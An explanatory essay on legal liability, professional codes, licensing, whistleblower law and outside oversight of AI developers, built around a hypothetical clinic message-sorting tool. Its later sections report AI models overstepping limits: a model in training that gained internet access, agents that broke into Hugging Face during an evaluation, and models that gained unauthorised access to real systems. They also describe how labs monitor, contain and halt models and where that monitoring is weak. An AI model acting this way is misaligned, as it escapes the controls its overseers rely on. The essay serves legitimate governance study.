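The classic warning is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), about a Ford Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire after a collision. The jury heard that Ford had known from its crash tests that the tank was vulnerable, and that the fixes were cheap. It awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. The appeal court upheld that sum and criticised Ford for putting off the fixes after balancing lives and injuries against profits. The case is in some tension with Hand's test,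 because a jury may punish a company for making the comparison of costs with injuries that the test requires.

Lawyers may therefore advise engineers to write less down. This gives a company little protection against ordinary damages, because a court asks what a reasonable company would have foreseen, and a company can lose because it never looked for the danger. It gives more protection against punitive damages, which usually depend on conscious disregard of a danger, because that is harder to prove without written records. So companies do have an incentive to stay ignorant, but a smaller one than engineers might fear.

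A company can also have its lawyers commission the analysis and try to keep it confidential. That may protect the document in court, but it can keep the findings from the people who maintain the product. American evidence law deals with a related problem by stopping claimants from using repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence. A 2005 federal law gives some protection to the safety analyses hospitals share with specialised organisations, while leaving the underlying medical records available to patients. A similar rule for AI developers seems worth trying if it leaves logs, test results and incident counts open to claimants. A broader rule would let developers hide the kind of information that California accuses OpenAI of withholding.

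The complaint that liability rewards paperwork is harder to answer. A company can easily show a jury a training certificate, and few jurors will think to ask what share of errors the trained nurse catches. A good lawyer for the patient will ask, however, and a company that has never measured it will look careless. Liability can then reward companies for measuring whether oversight works, but only in cases that reach that question.

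The Tesla verdict came more than six years after the crash, and the software had changed many times by then. The Garcia settlement produced no finding that other developers could learn from. Most patients whose messages the sorter missed will never discover that software was involved. If only one of seven seriously injured patients sues, the company faces about a seventh of the cost of its errors.

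A contract can close part of this gap. Bauer argues that a provider can prove its human backup is real only by promising to pay when the backup fails. If failures are hard to prove, the promised payment has to exceed the loss. For example, if a clinic can prove half of the failures and each costs it $100,000, the provider must promise $200,000 per proven failure for the clinic to break even. In Bauer's model, American courts would enforce only compensation for the actual loss, so the clinic would recover half of its losses on average. The provider must also be able to pay, and Bauer notes that insurers began to exclude generative AI from some coverage in January 2026. The model is calibrated from legal sources and hasn't been tested on real contracts, but even without it, a clinic can ask what the provider will pay if the reviewers miss a stroke.

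## Do individual engineers have a professional duty?

Most legal duties on AI products fall on companies. Under the EU AI Act, an engineer counts as a provider only if they market a system, or put it into service, under their own name. An injured person can in principle sue an employee for negligence, but claimants nearly always sue the employer, which is liable for its employees' mistakes and has more money.

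Criminal law sometimes applies to individual engineers. In 2017 a US court sentenced James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer, to 40 months in prison for helping to design software that let diesel cars cheat in emissions tests. Liang's crime involved deliberate deceit. An engineer who merely leaves out a failure analysis will rarely have committed a crime, so any personal duty to do one probably comes from the profession.

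### What the codes require

The best-known codes come from two professional societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). The ACM code is closer to the three practices. Under that code (ACM, 2018), computing professionals should evaluate systems thoroughly, including their possible risks, and take "extraordinary care" with machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers must carry out "frequent reassessment of risk as the system evolves in use" or not release it. This applies to the message sorter because its miss rate can rise as its patients change.

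ACM also expects developers to plan to monitor for security threats, and leaders to monitor how society uses systems that have become part of its infrastructure. Professionals must report signs of risks that might cause harm, and may have to "blow the whistle" if their leaders do nothing.

The IEEE code is shorter and more general. IEEE members agree to put public safety first, to "disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public", and to take on work only if they are qualified or have disclosed their limitations. The code has no clause on monitoring or on systems whose behaviour changes. Neither code explicitly requires engineers to give people a way to supervise or stop a system, so human oversight is at most implied. AAAI, a society for AI researchers, adapted its code from ACM's.

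ACM addresses its code to everyone who works in computing, but most of the sanctions in its enforcement procedure matter only to people active in the society. They include a letter of admonishment, a ban from conferences or publications, suspension and expulsion. IEEE (2022) can censure members, take away a senior grade, suspend them or expel them. None of these sanctions stops anyone from writing software, so the message sorter's lead developer could be expelled from ACM and still release new versions.

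ACM normally expects complaints within 180 days of the violation. If a developer skipped the failure analysis a year before a patient was harmed, that deadline has passed, although the chair of the ethics committee can make an exception. IEEE allows five years, counted from the discovery of the violation if nobody could reasonably have discovered it sooner. ACM may also decline a complaint about a matter that is already the subject of a lawsuit or government investigation, as the most serious product failures often are. ACM's council did act in one case, described in Communications of the ACM, but it concerned a researcher's conduct around two academic conferences, not an unsafe product.

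### Does the ACM code change what developers do?

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested this with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer and chose what they would do in eleven ethical dilemmas. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was built on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it was built on the ACM code and showed them a short version of the code. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any dilemma, among either students or professionals.

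In one dilemma that resembled the Volkswagen case, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code of ethics chose to write software that would cheat a test, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

The experiment can't show that codes are useless. With groups this small, it would probably have missed a real difference of ten percentage points. The comparison group had also been told that ethics mattered at the company, so the experiment compared the ACM code with a general appeal to ethics. And answering a questionnaire carries no risk, whereas an engineer who refuses a manager's order can lose their job. McNamara and colleagues cite several studies in other fields in which codes did reduce unethical choices, and others that found no effect. Still, showing developers a code once seems to have little influence. Many have never seen the ACM code, since only 39 of the 105 professionals already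 knew that it existed.

News of a real scandal may work better. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen case afterwards had chosen to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The researchers didn't assign this knowledge at random, so the difference may arise because students who follow the news are more careful. Still, a company could easily start each failure analysis with an account of a past accident, such as the Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian.

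### Technical standards and competence

An engineer who wants more detail than a code provides can turn to technical standards. IEEE 7009, published in 2024, covers fail-safe design in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. It has procedures for testing and measuring how safely a system fails, on a scale from weak to strong, and for improving a system that does badly. It would help the message sorter's maker more with outages than with missed messages, because a missed message gives the software nothing to respond to. The standard is voluntary, but an engineer can cite it to a manager who thinks a stop button is unnecessary.

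Both societies leave it largely to engineers to judge whether they are competent for a task. European standards put this responsibility on the company. CEN-CENELEC's draft on risk management has a clause headed "Competence of personnel", directly after one on management's responsibilities. A clause with the same heading in ISO 14971, the medical device standard, requires people who manage risks to have suitable education, training, skills and experience, and the company to keep records of this. A company that followed such a rule couldn't assign the message sorter's failure analysis to someone just because they were available. But the rule doesn't require any engineer to pass an exam or sign the analysis.

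### What a licence adds

In some other branches of engineering, American states require a state-licensed professional engineer to seal certain documents, such as the structural plans for a public building. The engineer who seals them takes personal responsibility for the work. A license typically requires a degree, several years of experience and passing two exams.

In 1981 two suspended walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel and killed 114 people. A change to the rods that held the walkways up had doubled the load on a connection, and nobody had done the calculation that would have revealed the danger. No court convicted the engineers of a crime, but Missouri took away the licences of the two responsible for the design because they had left out that analysis.

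Most software developers need no licence. The council that writes the American licensing exams introduced a software engineering exam in 2013 and dropped it after April 2019, by which time only 81 people had taken it. Employers didn't ask for the exam, so developers had little reason to take it. Many states also exempt engineers who work for manufacturers from licensing, so even some people who design cars or machines don't have a licence.

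Canadian provinces restrict the title "engineer" to people with a licence, and regulators have objected to unlicensed "software engineers". Alberta exempted software titles in 2023, after its regulator lost a court case against a technology company. A protected title helps customers recognise who is qualified, but it does little for patients if someone without a licence can still build the software that sorts their messages by calling themselves a "developer".

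The nurse who checks the sorter's labels, by contrast, has a licence and can lose it. Lawmakers sometimes rely on licensed professionals to check software. *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* notes that in 2016 Congress exempted some medical software from FDA regulation if humans "independently review" the basis for its recommendations, presumably because it expected doctors to override the software's errors. The experiments on doctors who received wrong advice suggest that this expectation was optimistic.

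Engineering bodies have started to respond to AI. Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers has overhauled its code of conduct, citing the rise of AI as one reason (ICE, 2026). In a 2024 ethics case, the US National Society of Professional Engineers criticised an engineer who had sealed AI-produced design documents after only a cursory review. These measures keep engineers responsible for designs that AI helped to produce, but they do not affect the people who built the AI.

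### Should courts judge developers as they judge doctors?

In an ordinary negligence case, the jury can decide that a whole trade has been careless, but in a malpractice case against a doctor, it may only ask whether the doctor departed from the customs of the profession, which usually takes expert testimony to establish. According to Choi's *AI Malpractice* (2024), this standard is neither higher nor lower than ordinary care. Courts use it because patients can die even when their doctors do everything right, and jurors would then find fault too easily.

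Choi thinks the professional standard suits an occupation if its practitioners must rely on judgement because the science is uncertain, if bad outcomes are therefore unavoidable, and if society needs the service even though it sometimes causes harm. Choi has argued that software developers meet all three conditions. But courts have consistently excluded developers from the standard, according to *Software Professionals, Malpractice Law, and Codes of Ethics* in Communications of the ACM.

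Choi finds the case for treating people who train AI models as professionals less clear. They use judgement, for instance in choosing a learning algorithm and its settings, often by trial and error. But they write little new code, and they can measure errors more easily than other developers, so experts may eventually agree on what good work looks like. Some errors are unavoidable because a model only approximates the world. Choi's main doubt in 2024 was whether society needed AI services. For now, Choi recommends strict liability for AI, which American lawmakers imposed on early aviation when flying was dangerous and not yet essential. Later, courts could apply the professional standard to matters of judgement, and ordinary reasonable care wherever experts agree on a baseline.

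Not every AI product is essential, even though AI has become far more common since 2024. A clinic that can switch off its AI message sorter and read messages in order of arrival doesn't depend on the tool the way patients depend on surgeons.

The professional standard could also weaken the three practices. A developer who had never audited for missed messages could defend the omission by showing that other developers didn't audit either, the defence Hand rejected in *The T.J. Hooper*. According to a review of Choi's article in Jotwell, AI developers may face much more liability under ordinary reasonable care, but under the professional standard courts would enforce good customs if the field adopted them. That is a reason to delay the professional standard until the customs are good. Until then, Choi's division of the work is sensible, because choosing a model's settings is a matter of judgement,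 while a jury can easily understand whether anyone counted the missed messages.

### Should AI developers need a licence?

Sharma (2025) proposes requiring a licence for anyone who builds commercial AI products. A federal board of engineers and members of the public would decide which work requires a licence, set technical and ethical standards, and investigate complaints. It could fine engineers, limit what they work on, or suspend or revoke their licences. Academic research and open-source contributions would be exempt.

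Sharma opens with the rush to build AI tools for Covid-19. Developers produced hundreds within months, some in under four weeks. Reviewers found basic errors in how the tools had been trained and tested, and in one review of 731 systems, only five had performed adequately in reliable studies. Hospitals had already started using some of the tools. Sharma argues that if engineers were licensed, such errors in a life-or-death product would be malpractice, and engineers would hesitate to sell it.

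Licensing would also give engineers more power to refuse their managers. Today, a manager who wants to skip the failure analysis can replace an engineer who refuses. If every replacement also needed a licence and could lose it for agreeing, the manager would find it harder to hire someone willing.

Critics reply that licensing often protects people who already have a licence. Sharma concedes that some American rules are hard to defend, such as those that require cosmetologists to train for ten times as many days, on average, as emergency medical technicians. Medical boards are short of money and staff and tolerate poor care. Sharma proposes a well-funded board with as many non-practising members as practising ones, and antitrust enforcement against boards that keep out competitors.

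These remedies don't settle what to put in the standards. Sharma models them on the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, which thousands of experts spent six years preparing. AI methods change so quickly that a manual written that way would be out of date on publication. A board could avoid this by setting standards for lasting practices, such as testing on unseen data and recording failure modes, rather than for particular techniques.

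The exemption for research is a bigger weakness. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during an internal evaluation, so the people who ran it might not have needed a licence. Any scheme that applies only once a product goes on sale would not cover accidents like this.

Sharma and Choi also disagree about the legal effect of licensing. Sharma expects courts to reject a professional standard of care for AI engineers until licences are mandatory. Choi argued in 2024 that licences are neither necessary nor sufficient for courts to adopt that standard. Courts gave it to doctors when medical education was still unsettled, and they have since stopped deferring to architects and engineers, even though both are licensed. This history supports Choi, so the case for licensing has to rest on whether it would make products safer.

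A narrower scheme seems more promising. The law could require one licensed engineer to sign the risk file of a product that can seriously injure people, as someone must seal the plans for a building. The message sorter's maker would then need one licensed engineer instead of forty. But that engineer would need the power to block a release. Otherwise the signature would only give the company someone to blame, a problem Elish warns about with human operators.

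### When an employer skips the work

Suppose a manager decides to release the message sorter without the tool that draws a daily sample for the nurse. An engineer who thinks this is dangerous can refuse to work on the release, record an objection, or report the problem to someone outside the team.

Refusing is risky, since most American employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason. Recording an objection is safer and often more useful. A good memo would describe the failure mode, estimate how many urgent messages the tool will miss, give the cost of the remedy, and ask a named manager to decide. The manager may reconsider if inaction has to be justified in writing, as the car industry's FMEA handbook requires for high-priority risks.

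But internal objections can fail. McNamara and colleagues note that Volkswagen's software engineers complained to management about the cheating software but did not go to the authorities. ACM's code allows members to disclose confidential information to appropriate authorities if it is evidence that the law or the code was broken, but the code can't protect them from their employer. IEEE may support engineers whose ethical stand threatens their livelihood, for instance by filing a brief in court, but it doesn't promise to, so engineers depend on whistleblower law for protection.

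California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing employees for reporting concerns, but it protects only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a person inside the company with the power to investigate, but the act doesn't protect disclosures to journalists. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. These protections don't cover an engineer on another team who finds the same evidence, or anyone at the company that makes the message sorter.

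Those people can rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. But if no law requires a failure analysis, skipping it is not a violation.

European law covers more people. The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects employees, contractors and job applicants, and since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. They can report inside the company or go straight to an authority, and the Commission's AI Office has run its own reporting channel since November 2025. If the employer punishes them, it has to prove it had another reason. The directive protects public disclosures only in limited circumstances, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent.

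The directive also applies only to reports of breaches of the law. An engineer who reports in December 2026 that a hiring tool has no failure analysis is reporting the lack of something the law does not require until a year later. The message sorter's engineers are more likely to be covered if their tool is a medical device, because device law already requires risk management and the directive also covers product safety.

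Engineers who report something dangerous but legal therefore have the least protection, although ACM would consider it their duty to speak up. One way to close this gap is to copy British law, which since 1999 has protected workers who report a reasonable belief that somebody's health or safety is in danger, even if their employer has broken no rule.

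## What do AI developers do in practice, and who checks?

Even where no statute applies, courts treat common practice as evidence of what reasonable care requires. Judging by surveys, many ordinary software companies skip basic checks. The largest AI laboratories do far more, but mostly under rules that they wrote themselves and can change.

### What surveys of ordinary companies show

Few good figures exist on how many companies have risk files, because companies keep them private. Surveys more often cover human review and testing. McKinsey's *The State of AI* (2025) reports a July 2024 survey of 1,491 people in 101 countries. Among those whose organisations used generative AI, 27% said that employees reviewed all of its output before use, and about as many said that employees checked a fifth of it or less. Reviewing everything clearly isn't the norm, though much of the output was probably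 harmless, such as draft advertisements.

Hospitals are a better comparison for the message sorter. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used AI or predictive models. Of those, 44% had tested them for bias, and 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data. The other 39% hadn't done the kind of local test that exposed the weakness of Epic's sepsis model. These hospitals are deployers, but the gap affects developers too, because they don't hear about faults from customers who never test their products.

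Both surveys probably make practice look better than it is. A clinic that checked the message sorter once, two years ago, and one that audits it every day would both say they had tested it. Neither survey included a question about the share of errors that reviewers catch.

### A duty that few employers were seen to meet

New York City has enforced a law on hiring algorithms, Local Law 144, since July 2023. An employer that relies heavily on an automated tool to choose candidates must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

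For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An applicant who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has concluded that the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it.

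The city did little to check whether companies complied. According to the New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the responsible department relied on complaints and received two in two years. It reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while state auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. Complaints are a poor way to detect violations of this kind of law, since rejected applicants seldom know that software played a part in the decision.

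Providers that exempt their own systems from the EU AI Act's high-risk rules must register them. This gives European inspectors a list to start from, which New York's inspectors lacked, but they will still have to examine the files.

### What the makers of AI agents publish

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents from public information and correspondence with their developers. Developers had published no internal safety test results for 25 of the agents, and there was no information about outside testing for 23. Thirteen agents could work at the highest levels of autonomy, and developers had published a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of those.

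The index measures only what developers disclose, and a developer may test an agent without publishing the results. Unpublished results are still a problem for a clinic choosing an agent to answer its patients. The clinic can't tell from a safety report on the underlying model how often the finished agent books the wrong appointment, because that also depends on the tools and permissions the developer has added.

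### OpenAI: containing and stopping its own models

The large laboratories publish more, and since the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 OpenAI has published a good deal about how it supervises models before release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* of 18 November divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) explains in detail the different protections the company uses at each stage.

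| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal use | Employees, in their everyday work | Training the model to behave as intended; filters; monitoring |
| Public release | Customers | The same training and filters; investigation of misuse afterwards |

A model needs to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI doesn't yet trust training alone to prevent harm, so it trains its most capable models without an internet connection and continually has its strongest models test the barriers. Internal use removes much of this protection, because a model that employees use in their work can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. OpenAI describes the move to internal use as a large change in risk.

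The company can halt research from a central "Control Room", which stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The stop works at the level of the computers that run the model, so it doesn't depend on whether a researcher built a stop function into a program. Output also stops if the Control Room fails. The "not sorted" display in the message sorter follows the same principle that a fault in the control should lead to the safe state.

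But the 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order. On 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring detected a model in training that had gained limited internet access. The alert came within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. The work stopped two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

That response was slow by OpenAI's own standard. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a month earlier, says the company expected staff to pause any activity if they couldn't dismiss a highest-priority alert within 30 minutes. Either this alert had a lower priority or staff missed the target. OpenAI now stops work automatically when monitoring detects internet access, which removes the human delay for this kind of failure. For other alerts, how long people take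 to decide may still matter far more than how quickly work can be stopped once they do.

In the August document, OpenAI also estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. Automatic detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not disclose what share of its total computing power the monitored models use. If they used half, monitoring would take about 10% of the total.

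OpenAI also reports a case in which monitoring improved its failure analysis. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed, during limited internal use, in ways the company's earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI suspended access and restored it in limited form only after turning the failures into new tests, starting to monitor whole sequences of actions and giving users more control.

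Safety cases, which are structured safety documents, are less advanced than OpenAI's halting system, which is already in operation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, calls them "an aspirational north star" and offers early guidelines. The company thinks a safety case should be required for continuing any major training run that uses trial and error, but concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

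OpenAI's own employees and members of its governing bodies do most of this checking. An internal advisory group can review decisions and settles disputes about whether to publish an incident, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. Outsiders have had some access. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another research group, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

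### Anthropic: a risk report and its reviewers

Anthropic publishes its own assessment of the dangers in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). The report argues through a series of numbered claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) is low. It also lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes. This is close to a safety case. The report also admits some lapses. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, these include an instance in which unrestricted agents ran without monitoring and had access to sensitive resources.

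METR, the independent evaluator, reviewed the section on misalignment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

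This is a much weaker endorsement than "METR agrees that the risk is low". Limited capability protects people only until a more capable model arrives, and if the monitoring is weak, the review gives no reason to think it would catch the change in time.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, described their review as "relatively lightweight", and gave Anthropic the right to veto or redact the review. Anthropic made no redactions. In the same month, it began to give evaluators much more access. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff received company computers, desks and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

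For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators wider access, letting them see extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up its research. It then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that material had been redacted, but readers can't retrace how METR reached those conclusions.

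METR used this freedom to disagree. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR would probably have left that out if it only wanted to please Anthropic.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its people have close social ties to the laboratories, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts laboratory staff. Gyges notes that such ties could disqualify an accountant from auditing a company.

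Gyges's strongest point is that METR lacks authority. It can publish a damning review, but it can't stop a training run or a release. METR's record on independence is better than Gyges allows, since it has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's reasoning in public, though nobody can know what a reviewer without METR's ties would have written.

A company can also withdraw a voluntary promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses a critic's complaint that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy abandons the company's earlier commitment to slow or stop unilaterally if it can't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. The change may make business sense, but an evaluator can hold a company only to the policy currently in force.

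### What the safety index measures

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes an index about twice a year that grades the leading AI companies. Krishan (2026) reports in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that seven outside experts graded nine companies for the summer 2026 edition. The index has six domains, which in the 2025 editions were risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

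Anthropic led in five of the six. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reports that it also ranked highest overall, but that the industry as a whole failed on "existential" threats, which could endanger humanity. In the same week, Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that a third-party review found leading companies had quietly retreated from some safety protocols.

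An index like this is useful for comparing what companies disclose and promise. It doesn't reliably show whether a safeguard works, because experts who grade published policies can't see how many alerts a monitoring team misses. Anthropic ranked first in the index in July, and three months later METR, which had read the internal risk report, doubted the company's monitoring. The two findings are compatible because Anthropic's greater disclosure also gave reviewers more to criticise.

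### What each checker sees, and what it can impose

| Checker | What it sees | What it can impose |
|---|---|---|
| EU market surveillance authorities | Technical files, logs and products, once the high-risk duties apply | Corrections, withdrawal from the market, fines |
| European Commission's AI Office | Answers to its questions; models it decides to evaluate | Restrictions, removal from the market, fines |
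| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Documents and testimony it demands | Lawsuits, and settlements that bind a company for years |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certifier | Written procedures and a sample of records | Loss of the certificate |
| Insurer | Answers on an application form, sometimes test results | Higher prices, exclusions or refusal |
| Business customer | Whatever the contract allows, and the product in daily use | Contract terms; taking its business elsewhere |
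| Voluntary evaluator, such as METR | Whatever the company agrees to share | Public criticism |

The authorities at the top of the table have the strongest powers but currently the least to enforce, because most duties for high-risk systems haven't taken effect. The rules for general-purpose models already apply. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent incidents. The Commission asked how many there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

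In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers point out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, for example on computing power and test results, and to follow up with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. The Commission is also still writing some of its procedures. Its rules for enforcement proceedings about AI systems, as distinct from models, were still a draft when the Future of Life Institute published its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) on 19 November.

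In the United States, the FTC polices unfair and deceptive business practices in most industries, and it doesn't need a special AI law to act against AI companies. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents. The agency has already treated a lack of testing and oversight as unfair. In 2023, it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition to spot shoplifters without testing its accuracy, monitoring its errors or properly training the employees who acted on its alerts. The settlement barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for this purpose for five years. But the FTC acted only after customers had faced false accusations, and it can't inspect every company that sells a message sorter.

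Certification reaches more companies but has a narrower scope. An auditor for ISO/IEC 42001 checks whether a company has a working system for managing AI, typically every year, with a full renewal after three. At the message sorter's maker, the auditor would ask who approves the failure analysis and look for signatures, but wouldn't focus mainly on whether the tool misses 5% or 15% of urgent messages. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, but a certificate for a management system doesn't settle METR's doubts about how well Anthropic's monitoring works. Some companies make a weaker claim than certification. OpenAI writes in its governance framework for Californian and European law that standards including ISO 42001 inform its approach.

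Insurers have a financial reason to ask about performance. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London that can pay out when an AI tool performs worse than it did in initial tests. Such a policy requires a baseline measurement and continued monitoring to show whether performance has fallen. Other insurers exclude generative AI, which protects the insurers, but developers learn nothing from it.

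For most ordinary products, the customer is the only outsider who looks closely. A hospital group with 50 sites could refuse to buy the message sorter unless the company supplies error rates for each age group, accepts monthly audits and agrees to tests with planted messages. A single clinic could ask for the same terms, but it has little bargaining power. The buyer would also have to use the results, and many hospitals in the survey evidently didn't collect such results.

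### Is it mostly for show?

Wilson and colleagues suggest testing any claim that a human is "in the loop" by asking what effect the person has and what work demonstrates that effect. Many companies would struggle to answer. The people assigned to the work may not even be doing it themselves, and a headcount would not reveal this. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, cites a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI lost their jobs because they had used AI to do the grading.

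Companies can interpret the EU's oversight duty loosely until the draft standard on oversight is finished. McClune also complains that nobody specifies how companies should meet the duty or who the overseer is, but that is an overstatement, given the AI Act's rules for deployers and the draft standard.

Outside checks have nevertheless changed what developers do. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used its own model to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged,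 and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic, not METR, discovered the fourth incident, because it had to collect its records for someone else. An outside check can therefore work before the checker has read anything, provided the checker demands the underlying records and not only the company's summary.

Reviews have also changed documents. In February, METR (2026) examined an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. It received a revised version in March and expected the public text to change accordingly. In May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and again expected a revision. Such revisions matter less than making the product safer, but they give the next reviewer more precise claims to test.

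Among ordinary products, Epic's sepsis model is the clearest case of a developer changing its product after outside scrutiny. After outside researchers published the model's poor results, Epic revised it and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it. The researchers had no legal power over Epic, but they had evidence from real patients that the company had to address, even if it disputed the findings.

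These cases don't show how often outside checks work, since companies and evaluators are more likely to publicise a check that led to something. Participation is also voluntary, so a company that expects a bad result can decline. Only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the danger from AI agents inside AI companies.

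Governments can intervene, as the US government did in 2026. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners so that officials could assess the model's capabilities, and that OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict two models because of their hacking abilities. These interventions clearly affected when customers could use the products, but it is much harder to judge whether the assessments covered the right dangers. In August the White House went through its model evaluation framework with the leading companies but declined to publish it, according to *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework it reviewed today* (Forlini, 2026).
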